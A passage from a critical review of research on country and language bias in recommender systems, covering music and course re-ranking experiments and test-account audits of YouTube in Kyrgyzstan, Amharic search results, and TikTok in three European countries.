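The article's text reverses the last two figures, but the detailed results confirm this order. Grouping users was associated with a large improvement, while a national definition of the mainstream added nothing. Even among listeners furthest from the mainstream, for whom a national definition might matter most, the lowest error was 20.42 with the national definition and 20.58 with the global one, a difference of less than 1%. Repeating the experiment with 500 random users per country gave almost the same results, so the unequal numbers of users do not explain the findings.

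Bauer and Schedl conclude that considering a user's country can notably improve accuracy. Their figures support only the narrower claim that training on people with a similar appetite for popular music helps. Even that claim is doubtful, because an eightfold drop in error is suspiciously large, and the researchers describe the play counts as scaled to between 0 and 1, a range in which an error of 218 would make no sense. The single model may have failed for a technical reason. The result does not contradict the finding that countries have their own hits, but it gives little reason to think that using that information this way improves predictions.

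### Assumed choices and older models

The simulated listeners are much simpler than real ones. They accept a track in every round, and they never replay a favourite because the models exclude anything a user has already heard. This exclusion alone could lower the local share. The sample contained 2,260 Finnish tracks and 39,614 American ones, so a Finn who had already heard the best Finnish songs would soon have run out of good local suggestions, but not of good American ones.

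Two other simulations suggest which results depend on such assumptions. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) varied how often users follow recommendations. The variety of what each person consumed declined over time with every recommender and dataset, and the acceptance rate mainly affected the level of variety, not the decline. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), which imitates an online shop, purchases became concentrated on fewer products under most recommenders, but users became more alike under only some. Neither simulation examined differences between countries. They make it less likely that the drift in the music simulation comes only from its acceptance rule, although the rule could still account for the drift's size.

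How much this matters to listeners depends on how much they use a service's recommendations. Matrosova and colleagues cite research showing that only a minority of streaming users rely mainly on algorithms to choose their music. But recommended playback makes up a large share of listening time on the Russian service Yandex Music, according to the *Sona Technical Report* (2026).

The results may also depend on the choice of software. Daniil and Hollink found that measured popularity bias varies with how researchers evaluate a model and which of the widely used software packages they choose. Both music studies from 2024 used RecBole, so any agreement between them could be partly due to the software.

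The models are also old. ItemKNN dates from 2004 and NeuMF from 2017. Yandex Music's newer Sona is a single generative model that produces a code for the next track, much as a language model produces the next word. In its final live test, it replaced the separate stages that had selected and ranked candidates. Results for ten-track lists from ItemKNN are weak evidence of how such a system treats local music.

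Direct repeats of the three studies with newer models are hard to find, and the hosts of LFM-2b, the original dataset, have withdrawn it over licensing problems. The closest recent work covers related questions. *Extending Logic Tensor Networks to Implicit Feedback for Representation-Aware Music Recommendation* (2026) adds fairness rules to the training of a matrix factorisation model, an established method that learns vectors for users and tracks. It reports success in a case study on the overrepresentation of music from dominant markets such as the US. In *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*, Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models' descriptions of listeners' taste are biased by the country the music comes from. Matrosova and colleagues released their Deezer records with all three sets of labels, so other researchers could run the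 original comparison on a current model.

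## Experiments on where the makers of courses, films and books live

The music studies examined what listeners in each country get. Researchers at the universities of Barcelona and Cagliari instead asked whether teachers, film producers and publishers outside the dominant country get a smaller share of recommendations than their share of the items or of users' ratings. *Characterization and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias in Recommender Systems* (Gómez Yepes, 2024) collects most of this work, whose co-authors include Ludovico Boratto and Maria Salamó.

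### Three American-dominated collections

The researchers used ratings of online courses from the COCO collection, of films from the site MovieLens, and of books from the site Book-Crossing. The United States was the largest provider in all three.

| Data | Items | Ratings | US share of items | US share of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courses | 12,472 | 1.3 million | 41% | 47% |
| Films | about 3,600 | 1 million | 70% | 77% |
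| Books | 14,137 | 356,000 | 88% | 92% |

Only the course dataset includes where the makers themselves come from. For films, the researchers looked up the countries of production and counted any co-production with an American partner as American. For books, they used the ISBN to find the publisher's country. An American edition of a French novel therefore probably counts as American, which would inflate the US share and hide foreign authors.

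Users rated American works about as highly as others. Films from the US averaged 3.56 out of 5 and other films 3.61, and the gap for books was just as small. Gómez Yepes concludes that users like both groups equally. But people mostly rate films they have chosen to watch, so the averages show that those who picked foreign films enjoyed them, but not how many others would have.

### One dataset, opposite skews

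The researchers trained five personalised models and gave each user a list of 20 items. Two of these models, ItemKNN and BPR, were also used in the music experiments. Of the other three, UserKNN recommends what similar users liked, while BiasedMF and SVD++ predict the rating a user would give each item. For comparison, the researchers added a list of the most popular items and a random list.

The table shows the visibility gap, in percentage points, for all items from outside the US. A negative number means these items made up a smaller share of recommendations than of ratings.

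| Model | Courses | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular | −24.5 | −10.9 | −8.4 |
| UserKNN | +2.4 | −8.3 | −0.4 |
| ItemKNN | −2.2 | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| BPR | −0.7 | −3.4 | +1.4 |
| BiasedMF | −4.2 | +16.1 | −8.4 |
| SVD++ | +1.1 | +14.6 | −8.4 |
| Random | +6.4 | +7.3 | +4.1 |

All five personalised models learned from the same film ratings, but three favoured American films and two, BiasedMF and SVD++, favoured films from other countries. This is probably because those two rank films by predicted rating, so a little-known film with a few high ratings can rank above a blockbuster. They were also only about half as accurate as BPR, which was the most accurate model for films and had the smallest gap.

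With books, by contrast, BiasedMF and SVD++ recommended almost nothing from outside the US. Gómez Yepes attributes this to the much greater imbalance in the book data. Another possible cause is that the researchers trained the two models for 20 and 10 rounds on films but only one on books. No model predicted book choices well (the best accuracy scores were about 0.01), so the book results are weak evidence of how a properly fitted system would behave.

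The course results depend heavily on the baseline. Gómez, Shui Zhang and colleagues (2021) report in *The Winner Takes it All* that recommender systems overexpose the US relative to its representation in the data. All five personalised models did so relative to the US share of courses on offer. Relative to its share of ratings, the two most accurate models, ItemKNN and BPR, favoured American courses by only 2.2 and 0.7 points, and two others gave them slightly too few places. UserKNN gave courses from other countries a share of places that was 2.4 points too high but a share of exposure that was 8.1 points too low, because it tended to put them near the bottom of the list.

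### Results by continent

Treating the rest of the world as one group can hide large differences within it, so Gómez and colleagues divided the same courses by the teachers' continent. They chose continents over countries because the teachers came from 74 countries, and the top 20 accounted for about 90% of the courses and ratings.

| Teachers' continent | Share of courses | Share of ratings | ItemKNN's recommendations | Most popular list |
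|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 52.7% | 58.0% | 58.4% | 71.6% |
| Europe | 19.7% | 18.1% | 18.7% | 14.2% |
| Asia | 10.4% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.7% |
| South America | 7.0% | 6.8% | 7.0% | 0% |
| Africa | 5.7% | 4.9% | 3.7% | 0% |
| Oceania | 4.4% | 6.9% | 8.1% | 9.5% |

Asian teachers offered 10.4% of the courses but received 4.0% of ItemKNN's recommendations. About four fifths of this gap already existed in the ratings, which the platform's own rankings may have influenced, and the model added the rest.

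A service that shows newcomers its most popular courses would do far more harm here than one that uses ItemKNN, because teachers in Africa and South America would disappear from the list. This comparison uses the visibility figures. The published exposure figures are less reliable, because they show African teachers with about 3% of the exposure on the most popular list, which is impossible if none of their courses appear on it.

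ItemKNN treated Asian films worse than Asian courses. They received 2.3% of the film ratings and practically none of the recommendations.

### Swapping one title at a time

To reduce these gaps, the researchers re-ranked the lists after the model had scored the items. They replaced items from over-represented groups with items from under-represented ones, starting with the swaps that reduced predicted relevance the least.

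Suppose the video service in country B shows two viewers five titles each. The target for local titles is 40%, which is their share of viewing. The numbers are the model's relevance scores.

| | Current list | Next local titles in line |
|---|---|---|
| First viewer | A 0.92, A 0.90, **B 0.85**, A 0.80, A 0.74 | B 0.72, B 0.60 |
| Second viewer | A 0.95, A 0.91, A 0.88, **B 0.84**, A 0.83 | B 0.65, B 0.62 |

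Two of the ten places go to local titles, so B is two places short of its target. The method proceeds as follows:

1. For each viewer, it pairs the lowest-ranked title from A on the list with the best local title off the list. The swap would cost 0.74 − 0.72 = 0.02 for the first viewer and 0.83 − 0.65 = 0.18 for the second.
2. It makes the cheaper swap, so the first viewer gets a third-choice thriller's place filled by a local title that scores almost as high. B now has three places.
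3. It calculates the first viewer's next swap, which would cost 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20. The second viewer's swap is now cheaper, at 0.18, and brings B to four places out of ten.

B has reached its visibility target with a total loss of 0.20 in score. But its titles are mostly low on the lists and get only 29% of the exposure, so a second stage moves them up. This stage also starts with the exchange that loses the least, swapping the second viewer's titles that scored 0.88 and 0.84. After four exchanges, local titles have 41% of the exposure. The first viewer's list now opens with the local title that scored 0.85, ahead of one that scored 0.92.

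With six continents, the method sorts the possible swaps by how much each would worsen the recommendations, and skips any that would take a place from a continent no longer above its target. Gómez and colleagues compared this with an earlier approach that raises an item's score if its continent is not yet on the user's list. The earlier approach closed the gaps only partly, because the bonus ends once a continent has one place on the list. It also favours items made on two continents, so an over-represented continent can gain along with an under-represented one.

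### The cost in accuracy

Accuracy usually fell by a few per cent. The table shows the change after both stages, when the target was each continent's share of ratings or its share of items.

| Data and model | Accuracy before (nDCG) | Ratings target | Items target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courses, ItemKNN | 0.207 | −2.9% | −5.6% |
| Courses, BPR | 0.140 | −4.8% | −4.8% |
| Courses, UserKNN | 0.037 | −8.6% | −8.1% |
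| Films, BPR | 0.140 | −1.0% | −4.4% |
| Films, ItemKNN | 0.120 | −1.8% | −5.7% |
| Films, BiasedMF | 0.059 | +12.1% | +8.5% |

The researchers call the losses negligible, which seems fair for films with the ratings target, but a company that tests every change for gains of a fraction of a per cent might not ignore a loss of 5%. BiasedMF became more accurate because it had been recommending too many films from outside North America, and re-ranking brought its recommendations closer to what users had rated.

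Most of the accuracy loss can come from the second stage, correcting exposure. For courses, bringing ItemKNN's visibility in line with ratings reduced its accuracy by only 0.1%. Correcting exposure as well raised the loss to 2.9%, because the accuracy score, like exposure, gives more weight to the top of the list.

These figures are averages over all users, and the researchers ran no significance tests because they had only one split of the data by date. A small average loss could fall mainly on a minority of users, particularly since the method keeps choosing whichever user would lose least from a swap.

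The re-ranking is also limited to titles that the model has already shortlisted, which for films meant the top 150 for each user. The average accuracy doesn't show this limit. With ItemKNN, Asian films still had only about 0.5% of the recommendations after re-ranking, against a target of 2.3%, and North American films still had 5.2 points too much exposure. The shortlists had probably run out of Asian films, which could also happen after candidate generation on a real platform.

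### Countries within a continent

Which regions benefit from a correction depends on how they are grouped. When the researchers corrected ItemKNN's film lists only for the balance between the US and everyone else, the combined share of non-US films came out nearly right, but European films received nearly all of the gain. They went from 7.6 points below their share of ratings to 0.8 points above it, while Asian films gained almost nothing.

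Grouping by continent causes the same problem on a smaller scale. Canadian and Mexican teachers belong to the favoured North American group even if the platform recommends only teachers from the US. In the film ratings used for a later experiment, the US accounted for 94% of North America's share.

That experiment tested CONFIGRE, a method that balances continents and countries together. It starts with 1,000 candidates per user and fills a list of ten in three phases:

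1. It goes through the countries from the least to the most represented and adds their items, as long as the country stays within its share of ratings.
2. If places remain, it lets a country exceed its share, provided that its continent does not.
3. It fills any places still left with whatever the model scored highest.

Gómez Yepes measured the result by adding up every country's gap, ignoring its sign. Half of this total is the share of recommendations that would have to move to another country for every country to meet its target.

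| Film model | Total country gap: original | Continents balanced | CONFIGRE | Countries recommended: original | CONFIGRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPR | 47.4% | 54.7% | 16.6% | 5 | 44 |
| SVD | 63.9% | 50.4% | 18.9% | 4 | 42 |
| UserKNN | 41.9% | 46.1% | 15.0% | 14 | 43 |
| ItemKNN | 36.9% | 35.4% | 5.3% | 35 | 61 |

For BPR and UserKNN, balancing only the continents increased the differences between countries. CONFIGRE reduced them for every model. Its effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of about 6% for UserKNN to a gain of about a third for BPR. The BPR gain is weak evidence that balancing countries improves recommendations in general, because such a large gain from reordering a model's recommendations suggests that the model was poorly fitted.

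### Does this ignore what users want?

A learner who wants the best statistics course may not care where the teacher lives. If a platform gives teachers from some continents extra places in its recommendations, it could be helping those teachers by showing the learner worse courses.

The researchers first answer that they aim to give each group exposure in proportion to its ratings or its items, rather than equal exposure. With the ratings target, that share comes from users' behaviour. The items target is harder to defend this way, because it ignores what users choose. The researchers also argue that learners benefit from courses from different parts of the world, and that choosing the swaps that reduce relevance least keeps the lists useful.

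The last argument relies on the model's relevance scores. If the model has little data on Asian films, it may underestimate how much a user would enjoy them, and a swap would then harm users less than it appears to. The accuracy test has a related weakness, because it counts a recommended film as a mistake if the user never rated it on the original site, even if they would have loved it but never came across it. Only a trial with real users could show whether the swaps leave them worse off.

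Gómez, Contreras and colleagues (2024) designed a later method, MOReGIn, to protect individual tastes directly. They found that genre and origin are related. In the film data, European producers did particularly well with comedy and North American ones with action, so a method that looks only at continents might give an action fan a European comedy. MOReGIn sorts each user's candidates into groups such as "European comedy" or "Asian action", then fills the list taking into account both the continents' overall shares and the user's own mix of genres. According to Gómez Yepes, it did better on the two aims together than methods designed for only one of them, with a slight loss of accuracy.

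This answers part of the objection, since an action fan keeps getting action films. But MOReGIn does not calibrate the mix of countries in each list to the user's history, so it could still recommend foreign films to someone who avoids subtitles.

### Home country or largest market?

As in the music experiments, no platform's engineers had tuned the models, so the skew towards American items came from the ratings and the type of model. The ratings may still contain a home-country effect, because MovieLens and Book-Crossing are American sites. But the US is also a very large producer of films and books, and these data are not enough to determine how much each factor contributes to its lead.

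In the course data, only 24.5% of the people who rated courses were American, but American courses received 47% of the ratings. Assuming that Americans and non-Americans rated equally often, at least about 30% of non-Americans' ratings must have gone to American courses, even if Americans rated no other courses. The US lead therefore does not come only from American learners. It could reflect foreign demand, or the platform may have promoted American courses abroad.

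Gómez and colleagues suggest that Oceania's courses attract more than their share of ratings because nearly all of them are in English. Spanish did not have the same effect. Among learners who took courses in Spanish, those in Spain mostly chose courses made in Spain, and those in South America mostly chose South American ones. Portuguese and Brazilian learners also kept mainly to their own country's courses, although they share a language.

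None of these experiments reports recommendations separately for users in each country, which a test for a home-country effect requires. Suppose a platform recommends Brazilian courses to Brazilians and American courses to Americans. If it swapped the two sets of lists, and the two audiences were the same size, every continent's visibility and exposure would stay the same.

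## Audits of live platforms with test accounts

The experiments on music, courses and films used models that the researchers had trained, so their results may not hold for YouTube or TikTok. To study a live platform from outside, researchers often use test accounts, also called sock puppets. These automated accounts imitate users while a program records what the platform shows them.

### How a test-account audit works

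An audit of the video service in country B might go like this:

1. A program opens the service in a browser with no history, from a chosen place and with a chosen language setting.
2. It gives the account a taste by playing a fixed set of videos, such as ten local dramas.
3. It browses by a fixed rule, such as clicking a random suggestion, and saves every list of recommendations.
4. Researchers label the saved videos, for example by language, and compare accounts that differ in only one respect.

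Two test accounts with the same history, one in A and one in B, differ only in location, whereas real viewers in A and B differ in many ways. As in the tests that change only a user's stated country, comparing two identical accounts in the same country shows how much recommendations vary by chance. If two identical accounts in B share six of ten recommended titles, and an account in A shares five with an account in B, location has made little difference.

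Even a large difference in results doesn't prove that the system treats the two countries differently. Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024) point out in *WEIRD Audits?* that the same algorithm gives different results in two countries if the available content differs. Changing an account's location therefore measures the combined effect of the ranking and the available content.

### A question from families in Bishkek

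Kyrgyzstan was part of the Soviet Union until 1991, and Russian is still an official language there alongside Kyrgyz. Escher and colleagues based their audit of YouTube on worries they had heard from parents. In an earlier study, the team had spent about eight months with 15 ethnic Kyrgyz families in Bishkek, the capital. The adults mixed the two languages, but many of the 46 children spoke only Russian, even when addressed in Kyrgyz.

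Parents blamed YouTube and feared that their children would lose Kyrgyz traditions along with the language. The researchers watched children play 74 videos, of which 70 were in Russian and none were in Kyrgyz. After one family blocked popular Russian bloggers, the children watched almost everything in English.

These observations could not show whether YouTube had steered the children towards Russian or they had looked for it themselves. The audit therefore examined the ways the children found videos: the home page, the search box and the suggestions that appear while browsing. It also tested what parents could do to get more Kyrgyz recommendations.

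The test accounts ran in browsers set to Kyrgyz, on computers physically in Kyrgyzstan. The team used each account only once, so no earlier activity could affect its results. In total, the team recorded 26,016 recommendations of 10,741 different videos.

Students from a university in Bishkek labelled the language of all 10,741 videos by hand, because the team found no public software that could transcribe spoken Kyrgyz. Titles were unreliable too, since YouTube automatically translates some English titles into Russian. Two students judged each video, and a third settled disagreements. Initial agreement between the two was 0.86 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.

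### New accounts in the capital and in a village

In the first experiment, the team recorded the top six videos on YouTube's home page for accounts with no history. They ran 232 trials in Bishkek and 232 at the same time in Kochkor, a village 200 kilometres away where people rarely speak Russian. In the 2009 census, 23.2% of Bishkek's population were native Russian speakers, compared with 0.06% in the region around Kochkor.

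In Bishkek, Russian and Kyrgyz videos were about equally common. Escher and colleagues express such comparisons as odds ratios. Here, the ratio compares the odds that a recommended video is in Russian with the odds that it is in Kyrgyz. The odds for each language are the probability that a recommendation is in that language divided by the probability that it isn't. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and the result for Bishkek was 0.998.

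In Kochkor the ratio was 1.15, slightly in favour of Russian. If 35% of recommendations were in Kyrgyz, for example, about 38% would be in Russian. The difference was just short of statistical significance. Neither language's share differed significantly between the village and the capital.

So new users in Bishkek did not get the mostly Russian videos that parents might have expected. The result from Kochkor is more troubling, because a system that reflected local speech would have shown mostly Kyrgyz there. However, YouTube may not have known that the accounts were in a village, since an internet address often reveals little more than the country or the provider's main city. Many native Kyrgyz speakers also understand Russian, and the audit did not measure what people in either place choose to watch, so it is unclear whether the equal split matches demand.

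### Searches in both languages

For the second experiment, the researchers took popular YouTube searches in Kyrgyzstan from Google Trends, a public tool that shows how often people search for a term. They used 59 terms that Google listed only under children's interests and 85 that it did not list there. They used test accounts to search for each term as people had typed it, then in Russian and Kyrgyz translation, and saved the top ten results.

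Children's searches returned mostly Russian videos, but 71% of those searches were in Russian, compared with 31% of the adult searches. The translations made the comparison fairer by providing equal numbers of searches in each language. Children's terms still returned more Russian results than adult terms (odds ratio 1.51) and far fewer Kyrgyz results (odds ratio 0.12).

Part of this difference probably comes from what children look for. Their search terms included the Russian cartoon *Masha and the Bear*, the witch Baba Yaga and "Russian fairy tales", which should arguably return some Russian videos even when typed in Kyrgyz. The comparison shows that children who follow their current interests will see a lot of Russian, but it doesn't isolate how YouTube treats children's topics.

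YouTube searches with distinctly Kyrgyz wording returned more videos in Kyrgyz than in any other language, and distinctly Russian searches did the same for Russian. Results skewed towards Russian when the language of the search was ambiguous. Of the 144 terms, 52 are spelled the same in both languages, including TikTok, Harry Potter and Minecraft, and for these the odds ratio was 4.81 in favour of Russian. If a fifth of the results were in Kyrgyz, a ratio of that size would mean about 55% were in Russian.

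The audit's clearest sign of a default to Russian is that words shared by Kyrgyz and Russian mostly produced Russian results, even though the browser was set to Kyrgyz and the computer was in Kyrgyzstan. Some of these words name Russian things, such as Baba Yaga, so Russian results were sometimes appropriate. A cleaner test would keep only words with no tie to either culture, such as "tractor" and "karaoke", which were both among the adult terms.

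Parents can partly avoid the default by translating a child's search into Kyrgyz before typing it, as Escher and colleagues suggest. That doesn't help when the search is a name that isn't translated, such as Minecraft.

### Browsing after ten videos

In the third experiment, a program gave each account a viewing history by watching ten videos for about five minutes each, or to the end if they were shorter. The ten were either children's or adult videos, and either Kyrgyz or Russian. The program then took eight browsing steps, each time clicking a recommendation or returning to the home page. The analysis covers 41 to 47 trials for each of the four types of history.

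Accounts that had watched Russian children's videos got mostly Russian recommendations at all eight steps, and accounts that had watched Kyrgyz videos for adults got mostly Kyrgyz ones. For accounts that had watched Kyrgyz children's videos, Kyrgyz was the most common language at the first step, but by the eighth YouTube was recommending more English videos (odds ratio 1.75) and more videos without words (1.60) than Kyrgyz ones. Escher and colleagues note that these accounts ended up with fewer Kyrgyz recommendations than accounts with no history.

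By the end of the audit, English and wordless videos had overtaken Kyrgyz ones, although the parents had feared Russian. This may be because children's videos easily attract viewers in other countries. The Bishkek group D Billions, for example, has one of the most viewed YouTube channels worldwide and a separate channel in Kyrgyz. A model that links videos with similar audiences or content could easily recommend a wordless cartoon with an international audience to someone watching a Kyrgyz one. Kyrgyz films for adults have fewer such links to foreign videos. The audit didn't test this explanation.

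The random clicks also affect the results. The experiment shows how easily recommendations drift away from Kyrgyz when a viewer has no preference, as may be true of a toddler. An older child who firmly preferred Kyrgyz cartoons would presumably keep choosing them, and each choice would give YouTube another signal, so they might see more Kyrgyz videos.

Many families in Bishkek share phones and televisions, so the team also tested shared devices. An account watched ten adult videos, paused for five minutes and then watched ten children's videos. If the adult videos were in Kyrgyz, the account got more Kyrgyz recommendations at every step than a child's own device did, even if the children's videos were in Russian. When both sets of videos were in Kyrgyz, Kyrgyz recommendations remained more common than Russian or English ones throughout.

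Sharing a device with an adult who watches Kyrgyz videos is therefore a simple remedy that doesn't depend on YouTube's help. The most frequent recommendations on these shared devices included many Kyrgyz films, which the researchers expect to appeal to both generations. But no real children took part in the experiment, so it doesn't show whether they would watch the films.

### Can supply explain the result?

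YouTube has many more videos in Russian than in Kyrgyz, but Escher and colleagues give two arguments that this does not fully explain the recommendations. The first is that Kyrgyz children's videos are plentiful. Two channels that parents often mentioned, one from a state broadcaster and one from UNICEF, together hold over 1,300 hours of video, which would take a child more than three and a half years to watch at an hour a day. Those channels and similar ones supplied only a fifth of the Kyrgyz children's videos that the audit found.

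This shows that YouTube had not run out of Kyrgyz videos, but the ratio of Kyrgyz to Russian videos can still affect how often it recommends each. If there were 99 Russian cartoons for every Kyrgyz one, a system that picked at random would show a Kyrgyz cartoon about once in a hundred recommendations, however many hours of Kyrgyz cartoons existed.

Their second argument is that English is the most common language of uploads, so a system that followed supply would mostly recommend English. This rules out a simple match with YouTube's worldwide catalogue, but the recommendations could still match the videos that people in Kyrgyzstan understand or already watch, among which English may be rare and Russian very common. Escher and colleagues themselves list the number and popularity of videos in each language as possible mechanisms, though they argue that finding the mechanism would not justify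 the outcome.

The conclusion also depends on the baseline. If Russian videos far outnumber Kyrgyz ones, an equal split on the home page gives Kyrgyz much more than its share of the catalogue. But when an account has just watched ten Kyrgyz cartoons, the later recommendations contain far less Kyrgyz than its viewing history. Supply is therefore a plausible cause of some of the skew. It doesn't explain as easily why accounts with an adult's Kyrgyz viewing history kept getting Kyrgyz recommendations, since Russian has the larger supply there too.

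### An American platform and Russian videos

On YouTube's home page in Bishkek, English videos did worse than videos in either local language, with odds about half those of Russian or Kyrgyz. They should have done best if YouTube, an American company, simply favoured content from its home country. The strong preference for Russian in ambiguous searches suggests that the system may favour a regionally dominant language. A study comparing only American and local videos would miss this possibility.

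Most of the Russian videos were not made by Kyrgyz creators who had chosen to use Russian. The students also recorded the apparent ethnicity of people on screen, and only 2.7% of 4,424 Russian-language videos featured anyone who looked ethnically Kyrgyz. This measure is rough because it relies on appearance and would miss a cartoon made in Bishkek. Still, language seems to be a reasonable stand-in for local content here, unlike in the case of French musicians who sing in English.

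A broader home-country effect is still possible. A company in Bishkek might have treated ambiguous words as Kyrgyz by default, or noticed that children's recommendations stopped being in Kyrgyz within a few clicks. YouTube Kids did not support Kyrgyzstan as a region at the time of the audit. But a Bishkek company that trained its system on viewing data from the whole Russian-speaking world might have produced the same skew. Because the audit covered only one company's system, it cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

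The result also does not establish a general rule about former colonies. Escher and colleagues tried to repeat the audit in Algeria, Haiti and Ukraine. In Algeria they expected French to have the role that Russian had in the original audit, but YouTube most often recommended recitations of the Quran. They decided that they could not interpret this without knowing more about local concerns. Language labels alone would not have helped much, because recitations recorded in Cairo and Algiers would both count as Arabic.

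### Amharic searches with harmful results

The children who weren't shown Kyrgyz videos saw ordinary cartoons instead. *I Searched for a Religious Song in Amharic and Got Sexual Content* (Nigatu and Raji, 2024) examines harmful content on YouTube in Amharic, an Ethiopian language with over 25 million native speakers. The researchers first interviewed 15 women who used YouTube in Amharic. Several had come across sexual videos after harmless searches for films, music or, in one case, a religious song before morning prayer.

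In the interviews, all but one of the women also described searching in an Ethiopian language and getting results in languages such as Spanish, Russian, Hindi or Turkish. Some could find Amharic videos only if they knew the exact title and spelling. One woman kept separate accounts for religion, education and entertainment so that disturbing videos would not interrupt a sermon.

The researchers then ran 61 searches between December 2022 and April 2023, without logging in and with all browser data cleared. They used both Amharic's own script, Ge'ez, and the Latin letters that many people type instead. They repeated every search for Ethiopia and for the United States, the United Kingdom, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where many Ethiopians live, and examined the top 50 results.

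| Script | Searches that returned sexual videos | Number of such videos in the top 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Latin letters | 19 of 31 | 2 to 10 |
| Ge'ez | 17 of 31 | 1 to 12 |

In Ge'ez, the search that returned the most sexual videos was the name of a children's programme. In two other examples, a sexual video was the fourth or fifth result. Opening one led to recommendations for more. When the video came from a channel that YouTube had verified, every recommendation was another sexual video from the same channel.

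Many uploaders appeared to know how to avoid moderation. Some wrote a harmless description in English and an explicit one in Amharic, or put explicit Amharic text next to a neutral photograph. Others tagged their videos with the names of popular television shows, which helps explain why the videos appeared in innocent searches. These methods work best if the platform's filters and reviewers handle English much better than Amharic, which is consistent with the uneven safeguards described earlier. Of the 90 channels that listed a location, 46 listed the US or the UK and none listed Ethiopia.

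The figures do not measure how common the problem is, and Nigatu and Raji do not claim that they do. They started with popular searches, then added harmless tags they had found on offending videos. This was a sensible way to find more such videos, but it makes the share of affected searches higher than in a random sample. They also ran no matching searches in English or another language, so the study cannot show how much worse Amharic speakers fare.

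Company-wide figures can also hide a high rate of violations in one language. YouTube reported that in the second quarter of 2023, nine or ten of every 10,000 views were of content that broke its rules. If Amharic accounted for one view in a thousand, and 1% of Amharic views were of such content, the Amharic rate would be about ten times the overall rate. Yet those views would add only 0.1 to the overall figure per 10,000.

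### TikTok in France, Italy and Sweden

*Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (Saffari and Pierri, 2026) is strongest in its comparisons between countries. The study ran three accounts for each combination of country (France, Italy and Sweden) and stated age (13, 16, 19 and 40). A virtual private network (VPN), which passes traffic through a server elsewhere, made each account appear to be in the right country.

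In the first part, around New Year 2026, the accounts only scrolled through TikTok's main feed. In the second, in April, they scrolled, searched for terms linked to harmful content and scrolled again. The two parts yielded 36,971 different videos. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked a sample of about a tenth of them for 13 kinds of harm, using eight still images from each video and the accompanying text. The 13 kinds were based on TikTok's guidelines, though TikTok permits some of them, such as gambling, for adults.

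The table shows results from the first part. Except in the last row, the figures are percentages of videos that the model flagged as harmful.

| | France | Italy | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts aged 13 | 24.5% | 27.9% | 23.7% |
| Accounts aged 19 | 22.5% | 48.6% | 38.4% |
| Videos also collected in another of the countries | 26.4% | 19.2% | 28.3% |
| English-language videos | 19.5% | 32.4% | 27.5% |
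| English share of the feed | 45.7% | 30.3% | 48.3% |

Italy had the highest rate of harmful videos at every age. Most of its lead came from sexually suggestive videos, which made up 23.8% of all videos there, compared with 12.2% in France and 15.8% in Sweden. Videos that also circulated in another country were no more harmful in Italy than elsewhere, but 41.7% of those collected only in Italy were harmful. Italy also led among English-language videos, so how the model classified Italian doesn't fully explain the difference.

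Saffari and Pierri conclude that the difference lies in the part of the pool that TikTok served only to Italian accounts. They can't tell whether that part reflects what people upload or how well TikTok moderates it. They chose the three countries because TikTok has different numbers of moderators for each language, with about 620 for French, 396 for Italian and 98 for Swedish. Sweden did not do worst despite having the fewest moderators, but Italy has the fewest relative to population, at about seven per million people compared with about nine in France and in Sweden. Three countries are too few to show that having fewer moderators per person caused the difference.

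Searches for harmful terms produced 35% to 56% harmful videos, and the rate returned to roughly its earlier level when the accounts went back to scrolling. A search for harmful content should return more of it, so the higher rate is weak evidence about recommendations. The return to the earlier level does show that searching had no lasting effect on the feed during the five days of testing in each country.

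TikTok's owner, ByteDance, is Chinese, so all three countries are foreign markets and the gap between them is not a difference between home and foreign markets. English was the most common language in all three feeds, while videos in the national language made up only 10% to 21%. As with Russian on YouTube, the most common language was not that of the company's home country. But without a baseline, these shares don't show that TikTok favours English.

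The AI model's labels are a weak point. On 300 videos that native speakers also labelled, agreement was only 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers combined both parts of the audit and adjusted for the model's errors in each country, Italy still had the largest share of harmful videos at ages 13, 16 and 19. At age 40, France's share was higher than Italy's, at about 49% compared with 38%. Italy also had the largest share by the native speakers' labels, but a different pair labelled each country's videos, so stricter judges could account for some of the gap.

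### Artificial behaviour and false locations

Test accounts behave simply, which gives researchers control but limits how well the results apply to real people. Saffari and Pierri's accounts waited only half a second to a second between scrolls. A platform that treats watch time as a sign of interest would classify them as uninterested in nearly everything. Their feeds are probably close to TikTok's default for each country, which makes them useful for comparing countries but a poor guide to what an engaged teenager sees.

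Saffari and Pierri suggest treating their results as an upper limit on what the algorithm can serve under simple rules, though a user who lingers on harmful videos could well see more. In *AutoLike*, Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025) built a program that learns which actions bring it closer to a chosen topic. On TikTok's Android app, it could like or watch relevant videos and skip irrelevant ones. In one experiment, TikTok showed it twice as much negative content about mental health as it showed a comparison account. Such a program could measure how many actions it takes to reach local videos in B and in A, but it imitates a determined user rather than a typical one.

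Faking a location with a VPN adds another uncertainty, because platforms try to detect automated accounts and may treat VPN traffic differently. Researchers abroad often can't avoid using one, since TikTok's feeds tended to match the account's real location without it. Nigatu and Raji used a VPN for every country except the United States, where they were physically present. Escher and colleagues avoided the problem by running their computers in Kyrgyzstan.

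In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues tried to repeat earlier audits of what influences TikTok's recommendations. They found that some of their rented servers were not in the countries the provider claimed. A study using such servers could therefore seem to compare Romania with Germany when one of the accounts was connecting from another country.

TikTok banned five of the team's accounts towards the end of the experiment and another 15 afterwards. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the team had to stop testing there. The bans call for some caution about the later Italian results from Saffari and Pierri, who saw no mass failures but couldn't rule out that TikTok treated their accounts unusually.

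TikTok may not have registered some of the test accounts' actions. Mosnar and colleagues used their right under EU law to request the data that TikTok held on their accounts. The viewing histories were almost complete, but most of the likes and follows were missing. The same was true of ordinary accounts used only on the website, while actions in the mobile app appeared as expected. Test accounts that like local videos on the website may therefore not signal any interest in them.

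### Results that date quickly

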